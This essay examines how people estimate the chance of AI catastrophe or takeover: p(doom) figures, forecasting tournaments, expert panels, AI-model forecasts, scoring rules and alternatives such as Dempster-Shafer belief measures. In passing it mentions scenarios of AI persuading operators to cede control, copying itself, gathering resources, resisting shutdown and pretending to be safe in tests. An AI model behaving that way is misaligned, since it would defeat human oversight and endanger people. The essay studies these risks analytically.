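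Other estimates range widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists figures as high as 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

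These people are not all estimating the same thing. Scribner notes that some mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) points out that Hubinger once gave a figure of around 80%. That figure was for existential risk, while Hubinger's newer one, "above 10%", is for AI killing everyone within ten years. Because the two figures cover different outcomes and the newer one is a lower bound, the gap between them may not reflect a change of mind. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which is critical of such estimates, misstates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

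Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Some of the people who give these numbers agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, estimates 10% to 20% and says that anyone who offers such a figure is making a wild guess. Wright also reports that the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling" to make their products seem awesome. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues really are scared.

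Thomas may well be right that they are sincere, but that doesn't make their estimates accurate. Hubinger's job presumably lets him see models before their release, which could help him judge how capable AI will soon be. It helps him much less in judging whether governments would respond in time, or whether a hostile system could kill everyone.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to collect estimates more carefully. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in scored forecasting contests, mostly on short-range questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of the volunteers who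 enter such contests.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated with others of their own type, and later in mixed groups. They were rewarded for persuading people as well as for accuracy, and typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The paper treats their forecasts as the best available for biological catastrophes, though not necessarily correct.

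The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

Participants also wrote their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more revealing than the numbers. One forecaster might suppose that AI would persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Another might imagine that AI would accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A third might expect AI to look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such speculation, but they say nobody in the tournament had special evidence or models that would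 make their hunches better than anyone else's.

The phrasing of a question can greatly change the answer. The institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but fell to one in 30 million when the institute asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Professional forecasters are presumably harder to sway, but a percentage may mean little to someone who isn't used to thinking about tiny probabilities.

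### What debate changed and what it didn't

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though the institute paid them to persuade one another. In April and May 2023 it tried a more intensive approach with 11 people "concerned" about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 "sceptics", mainly superforecasters. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median sceptic gave 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives final medians of 20% and 0.12%, still about 170-fold apart.

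The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between them. They disagreed about broader questions, such as how quickly technology changes society and how well people cope with new threats, which no single test of an AI system would settle.

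The two groups were closer on other questions. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would have severe negative effects over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned gave a 32% chance, and the sceptics 1%, that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. That gap is still wide, but far narrower than the one for existential catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or an extreme collapse of the population or economy. This definition excludes a takeover that leaves many people alive in a growing economy.

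### Surveys of AI researchers

Before the tournament, people mostly relied on a survey by the research group AI Impacts for expert opinion. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey asks researchers to suppose that machines can outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. In 2023, according to an AI Impacts summary that DailyAI reproduces, between a third and a half of respondents gave it more than 10%, depending on which of four versions of the question they answered.

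The press often reported this as a 5% chance of extinction, but the question mentions extinction only as an example and sets no deadline. The format may also raise the figure. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter 0.0001% and make the other four numbers add up to 99.9999%, and many people would round to 0% or 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey.

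The survey answers about timing are another reason for caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two medians from the 2023 survey. Researchers expected machines that could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. Businesses would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long delay. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. The survey's own paper, which Shendruk quotes, reports signs that these experts are not accurate forecasters across its questions.

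### Regular panels and AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeats its questions to track how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, which is consistent with his criticism, because he and Kapoor object to governments relying on probabilities of extinction but think that forecasting benchmark scores or economic effects is worthwhile. The panel defines "expert" broadly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers one round from that year, counts 97 research staff at policy think tanks and 60 economists among 277 experts.

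In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

That September the Forecasting Research Institute launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which puts similar questions to AI models each week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The published forecast is the median of four models' probabilities. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

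| Median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Experts think the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died.

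LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. So superforecasters seem to expect serious accidents but doubt that these would grow into the worst outcomes, which may explain their low estimates of extinction in the 2022 tournament.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher figures from another panel. Its 272 experts considered 24 areas of risk and gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of them. The lowest figure in a chart that Scribner prints from the study is 12.8%, for false information. It is hard to believe that these experts see a 12.8% chance of false information killing 800 million people by 2030. They probably had a much milder catastrophe in mind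 than the one LEAP asks about, but readers can't tell that from the two headline percentages alone.

AIRO has a practical advantage because AI models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. They also have a good record on ordinary questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. But the four models gave different probabilities for a catastrophe by 2050, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also says that AI now equals or beats the best humans at traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to find out how well it does on other kinds. The models also learned from human writing and can look up human estimates online, so AIRO's results are not independent evidence that the human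 forecasts are about right.

### How scoring works

With ordinary forecasts, people can settle such disagreements by waiting. Harford explains that Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them make measurable predictions with deadlines and then checking what happened. This method doesn't work for a prediction that everyone will die. Nobody would be left to check it if it came true, and survival past the deadline wouldn't settle the disagreement, because that was the most likely outcome whether the true risk was 10% or one in a million.

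A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right, so researchers score forecasters on many questions. Most tournaments use the Brier score, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of *p*, the score is (*p* − 1)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score, where higher is better, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast would score −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry. Under both rules, forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they believe.

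The two rules differ most in how they treat rare events. A forecaster who gives an event no chance at all gets a Brier score of 1 if it happens, which is bad, but good forecasts on other questions can make up for it. Under the logarithmic score, no number of good forecasts can make up for that mistake, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Narayanan and Kapoor give three objections to trusting forecasts about AI from people who are good at forecasting ordinary events. Being good at predicting elections does not show skill at predicting something as different as a takeover. The questions that matter most take decades to resolve. And overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score.

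### A mistake that scores barely detect

To support the last objection, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, and many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so when the true probability is one in a million, G's forecast is ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

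G's habit affects only the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating 1% when the truth is *p* is (0.01 − *p*)², which is at most one in ten thousand. Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage is about one in three million. Luck, however, makes scores on single events vary by around 0.3, and shrinking its effect tenfold takes a hundred times as many forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score to be confident of coming out ahead. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities but would still require about a hundred million.

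More generally, if G's lowest forecast is ε, the required number grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score. They conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of rare events from a forecaster's record.

This is too strong, because the huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same events, they share most of the luck, which cancels out in a comparison of their scores. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, including roughly 1,000 about events with a true probability below 1%. Researchers could reduce the number further by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen. If none do, the forecasts were probably too high.

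Still, no forecaster has anything like this record for rare catastrophes. Even if someone collected several hundred suitable questions, they would have to be about events such as floods, coups and bank failures. A forecaster who did well on them would have shown that they judge small probabilities well in general, which has some value, but not that they know what a superintelligence would do.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

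Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Forecasters earn more the better they predict one another's forecasts. In theory, if everyone works hard and judges evidence well, their estimates will gather around the truth, so the best way to predict other people's answers is to look for the truth oneself. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from traditional scoring. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions.

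According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt that more effort helps with AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to study. Forecasters may have had no easier way to guess in 2022, but the institute has since published its medians. A forecaster in a future tournament could start from one of these, 3% or 0.38%, adjust it slightly for recent news and expect others to do the same. Estimates might then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk. There was little sign of this in 2022, when participants kept disagreeing despite the incentive to match each other, so for now the problem is a reason to be suspicious of any future consensus.

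### Who ends up in the sample

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that someone who believes this can reasonably think the change might be for the worse. In the smaller community that works on AI safety, a high p(doom) can also be a way to show commitment. At a 2026 summit for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, the 59 attendees who answered a survey gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, so this figure can't be taken as the view of experts in general. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

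Other biases can make estimates too low. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone may refuse to work at an AI company, or may leave, as Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over its pace of development. Wright reports that Kokotajlo has put his p(doom) at 70%. Those who stay may have a financial reason to believe that their work will turn out well. Superforecasters earned the title on questions where little usually changes within the time allowed, which may have taught them to be too sceptical of dramatic change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasts might be too low, but they set this aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom must justify their own estimates. That may be a reasonable rule for a political debate, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

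Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. The results leave out sceptics who decline to give a number, which probably raises the averages, but there is no way to tell by how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates, since the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily. They explain in a footnote that a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities gets the best expected score by stating the mean of those probabilities, which can be far above the median. A forecaster equally torn between one in a million and 10%, for instance, should say 5%. But the forecaster should also use 5% when betting on the event, so this part of their complaint seems weak.

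### Why forecasters still give numbers

Forecasters reply that describing probabilities in words is worse than using numbers. In a classic exercise, 23 NATO officers gave numerical values for common phrases about probability, and their answers varied widely. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, shortly after Hubinger's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano may mean a 2% or a 40% chance, and he may mean next year or by 2030. Hubinger's statement has faults, but it is easier to disagree with.

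People can still misunderstand numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor found this bewildering and wrote that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic. Defenders of forecasting could point out that this remark makes sense only if Narayanan and Kapoor also have a number in mind, around 0.015%. Because Khan gave a percentage, other people could at least see that they disagreed with her.

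Numbers also let people see opinions change. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. During those weeks, some newspapers and magazines assured readers that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters of AI risk could also say in advance what would change their minds. If an AI-enabled cyberattack cut off electricity across the United States for a day, someone who had put the risk at one in a million might raise it to one in a thousand, while someone at 10% who had expected such an attack might barely change their estimate. But Metaculus users had a steady supply of news about Russian troops and got their answer within three months. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned could find hardly any evidence that would bring their estimates together by 2030.

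Harford's main objection is that swapping p(doom)s is a poor way to begin a serious conversation. He retells a story about strategists at a mainframe manufacturer who forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been accurate and still useless, because they hadn't asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Sarma and colleagues suggest making forecasts more useful by asking for the probability under different policies. AIRO's white paper includes preliminary forecasts of this type. These are even harder to check than ordinary forecasts, because only one of the policies will ever be tried.

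### Whether near-term accuracy helps

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended current trends.

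Experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and superforecasters 9.7%. Forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

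The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold noticeably different views on extinction from the least accurate quarter. These results are weak evidence on whether the experts' 3% is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%, since there were only 38 questions and many had nothing to do with AI.

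More recent forecasts show the same pattern for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of predictions and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who expects faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. By September it had reached 94%. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about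 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

These errors matter for takeover because expecting superintelligence to be far away is one reason to give it a low probability. LEAP's experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If the superforecasters of 2022 assumed slow progress and would now raise their estimates by the same factor, their median would rise from 0.38% to about 2%. This illustration is rough, since LEAP asks about the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction, but it suggests that correcting the mistake about speed could remove much of the gap with the AI experts' 3%.

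However, the same record supports the sceptics on AI's economic impact. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and they were right. People can therefore underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how quickly it changes the world, and a takeover depends on both. It also depends on what goals the systems have and whether people can correct them, and none of the resolved questions tested forecasters' judgement on either.

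The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the superforecasters will have badly misjudged the speed of progress again, but their estimate of what such a system would do to humanity will remain untested.

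## Ways of stating uncertainty without a single probability

A forecaster who gives takeover a 5% chance may have strong evidence or hardly any, and the percentage doesn't show which. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to state how much evidence supports an estimate, and a policy brief from May 2026 applies one of them to catastrophes caused by AI.

### Risk and uncertainty

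In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. People can measure a chance by calculation, as with a perfect die, or by counting past cases, as with fires. In one of his examples, champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as an ordinary cost and pass it on to customers.

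Economists call uncertainty Knightian when a situation is so unusual that nobody can assemble a group of similar cases. AI takeover is an extreme example. Carpenter and colleagues think AI poses an even harder problem, because nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, whereas Knightian uncertainty concerns events that people can list, even if they can't give them probabilities.

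Knight also conceded that when someone faces only a single case, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. A person who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the odds were even, even if three-quarters of the balls are red. If this is right, a government should treat a poorly founded 5% estimate of takeover risk the same as a well-founded one.

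### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people treat known and unknown odds differently. In the best-known example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with known odds, one in three for red and two in three for "blue or yellow".

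No set of probabilities fits both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who prefers red to blue must think *r* > *b*. Someone who prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which means *b* > *r*. People who make both choices do so deliberately and consistently, and Ellsberg did not regard them as confused. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest.

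The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions two reasons for caution. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than people usually assume. People may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, in which case ordinary probabilities can explain their choices.

### Ranges of probability

We can describe Ellsberg's bettors as giving red a probability of 1/3 and blue a probability anywhere between 0 and 2/3. The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's opinion by a set of probabilities like this. Philosophers compare the set to a committee whose members each assign a precise probability to every claim and update as usual when new evidence arrives.

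A range of probabilities can show how much evidence there is as well as which way it points. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.5. A person with no reason to favour either side might also say 0.5 for a possibly biased coin that nobody has tossed. Someone using ranges would give 0.5 for the first coin and 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single probabilities reply that they can also distinguish the coins, because one more toss would barely change their estimate for the first but would change it a lot for the second. They can, but someone who hears only "0.5" doesn't learn which coin it describes.

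A range can also replace an assumption that nobody can justify, such as independence. If six conditions are independent and each has a 50% probability, the chance that all six hold is about 1.6%. If nobody knows how they are connected, that chance could be anything from 0 to 50%. If each condition has a 90% probability, the range is 40% to 90%, because the chance that at least one fails is at most six times 10%, or 60%.

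Ranges can also respond awkwardly to evidence. If someone who knows nothing starts with the full range from 0 to 1, no evidence can narrow it. Probabilities of 0 and 1 stay where they are, and the probabilities between them still fill the gap. People can learn only if they start with a narrower range. Take a range from 0.1% to 25%, the starting medians of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. Suppose researchers then find evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives a new range from about 1% to 77%. The upper end is now 78 times the lower end instead of 250 times, but the gap in percentage points has tripled.

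New evidence can even turn a precise estimate into a range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the committee members all give takeover a 5% chance but disagree about what good behaviour in safety tests means. If a new system passes every test, members who take this as a sign of safety will lower their estimates and those who suspect the system is pretending will raise theirs, so the committee's estimate will widen from 5% to a range.

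### Whether acting reveals a probability

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's opinions are single probabilities updated by a fixed rule, object that giving a range evades the question. They argue that a government must either pass a law or not, and that an observer can work out which probabilities would justify its choice. They conclude that a minister who refuses to state a probability still has one, and that the minister's decision reveals it.

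Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias. One bet loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. If your probability of heads runs from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so it seems reasonable to turn down either one. But taking both bets guarantees $5, which you give up if you turn both down. Other philosophers replied that some rules for making decisions with a range of probabilities forbid turning down both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga accepted this point in an erratum.

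Ellsberg's urn is a more direct reply to the claim that actions reveal probabilities, since no probabilities fit his bettors' choices. Even when some probabilities do fit, a choice usually reveals little about them. Suppose a safety law costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (a low figure, chosen for simple arithmetic). The law is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%. The sceptics in the 2023 study ended with an estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%, so both groups should support the law, as should anyone whose estimate falls between theirs. A government that passed it would reveal only that it considered the probability higher than 0.02%.

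This reply works less well for expensive laws. If the law cost $100 billion, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 2% to justify it, and the two groups should disagree about whether to pass it. Because the range doesn't settle that question, the government needs another rule, such as maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability suits randomness, but that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mainly from ignorance. Lohn therefore recommends replacing a single probability with two measures from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

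Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief measures how much evidence you have that the next roll will be a star. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief is 1/6. Plausibility measures how much the evidence allows for a star. Two sides are definitely blank but the other four could all have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If someone asks for the probability, you might answer 1/3, because one in three of the sides you have seen has a star. Each is a correct answer to a different question, and all three would be equal if you had seen all six sides.

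Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), their certainty that it won't (*N*) and their ignorance (*I*). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out.

Two experts can mean very different things by the same probability. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and has strong evidence against a catastrophe, so its Plausibility is only 0.25. The second has almost no evidence either way, so the Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker might reasonably plan for a one-in-four chance after hearing the first expert, but should probably pay for research before relying on the second expert's 25%.

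The formula for turning a triplet into a probability is only a convention. It assumes that the expert's ignorance would divide between catastrophe and safety in the same proportion as the expert's evidence. Splitting the second expert's ignorance equally instead would give a probability of 49.9%. The formula also gives strange results when there is no evidence on one side. For example, the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] represents very little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%.

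Triplets may still help to locate a disagreement. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which give the original probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and doubts that it describes the real groups. They probably differed about the case for catastrophe as well, since the concerned found it significant that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics emphasised that sweeping changes tend to be slow. This can't be confirmed, because the participants weren't asked for triplets.

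### Combining two witnesses

The theory also has a method, called Dempster's rule, for combining evidence from several sources. *Probability judgement*, a conference talk by Shafer (2016), introduces it with the example of a friend, Betty, who is 90% reliable and reports that a tree limb has fallen on Shafer's car. Her report justifies a Belief of 0.9 that a limb fell. Because an unreliable witness can still be right, the Belief that no limb fell is zero, and the remaining 0.1 is ignorance.

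In Lohn's example, two witnesses accuse different people of the same murder. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer and the witnesses' reliability is independent, there are four cases:

| Mrs. Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Chance before comparing their stories | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
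| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible, since they contradict each other |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Nothing |

Dempster's rule removes the impossible case and divides the probability of each remaining case by their total, 0.40. This gives a Belief of 0.5 that Mustard is guilty and 0.375 that Plum is, with 0.125 left as ignorance. Mustard's guilt has a Plausibility of 0.625, which includes the 0.125 because ignorance isn't evidence against his guilt.

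The rule discards the conflict between the witnesses, which was 60% of the total. An alternative, Yager's rule, counts that conflict as ignorance, which gives 0.20 to Mustard, 0.15 to Plum and 0.65 to ignorance. A jury might find this more sensible, since it has reason to trust both witnesses less when two supposedly reliable people contradict each other.

Lohn applies both rules to two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of an AI catastrophe. The result depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%:

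| Treatment of the remainder | Dempster's rule: Belief, Plausibility | Yager's rule: Belief, Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| All certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

Depending on the method, the same two opinions produce a Belief from 0.03 to 0.32 and a Plausibility from 0.042 to 1. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and says the right method depends on the type of conflict and on whether the sources are independent.

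Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is a serious problem for estimates of takeover. In Shafer's example, two friends both report hearing a burglar in the house. An analyst can't combine their reports directly if both might have mistaken a dog for the burglar. People who worry about AI have often read the same books and accepted the same arguments. Suppose that 50 of them each have a Belief of 0.05 in catastrophe and assign the remaining 0.95 to ignorance. Dempster's rule would combine these into a Belief of 0.92, even if all 50 were repeating a single argument. For experts who have assessed the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is more like taking an average. For the two experts in the table's last row, it gives a Belief of 0.052 and a Plausibility of about 0.75.

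### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Lohn also acknowledges that rules for combining evidence can produce paradoxes, and cites *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, two doctors examine the same patient. One is 99% sure the patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure it is concussion, and both give the remaining 1% to a brain tumour, so each rules out the other's main diagnosis.

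*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) sets out the calculation. The tumour is the only diagnosis the doctors share, and each gives it a weight of 0.01, so its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Every other pair of diagnoses is contradictory, so the conflict is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain. The rule would likewise make an AI takeover certain if one AI expert were 99% sure that AI will bring prosperity, another were 99% sure that it will bring a human dictatorship, and each gave the remaining 1% to a takeover.

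Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. If each doctor could rule out the other's diagnosis, only the tumour would be left, and combining the doctors' probabilities with Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) explains that such results arise when a case doesn't meet the rule's assumptions, and that analysts facing a conflict first discount each source according to its reliability. Even if the analyst considers each doctor 99.9% reliable and counts the remaining 0.1% as ignorance, Belief in a tumour drops from 1 to about 0.06. At 90% reliability, it is about 0.01, with meningitis and concussion at 0.47 each.

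Discounting fixes the medical example but makes the method harder to trust, since a 0.1% doubt about the doctors lowers the answer from certainty to 6%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't repair the rule when the conflict remains high. For takeover, analysts would have to decide how reliable each expert is without any record of correct forecasts about comparable events. They would do better to publish the experts' separate triplets than to combine them into one.

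### Asking experts for more than a number

Lohn recommends that policymakers continue to ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help a legislator distinguish an expert who has good reasons to expect safety from one who has merely seen no proof of danger. Following this recommendation doesn't require any rule of combination.

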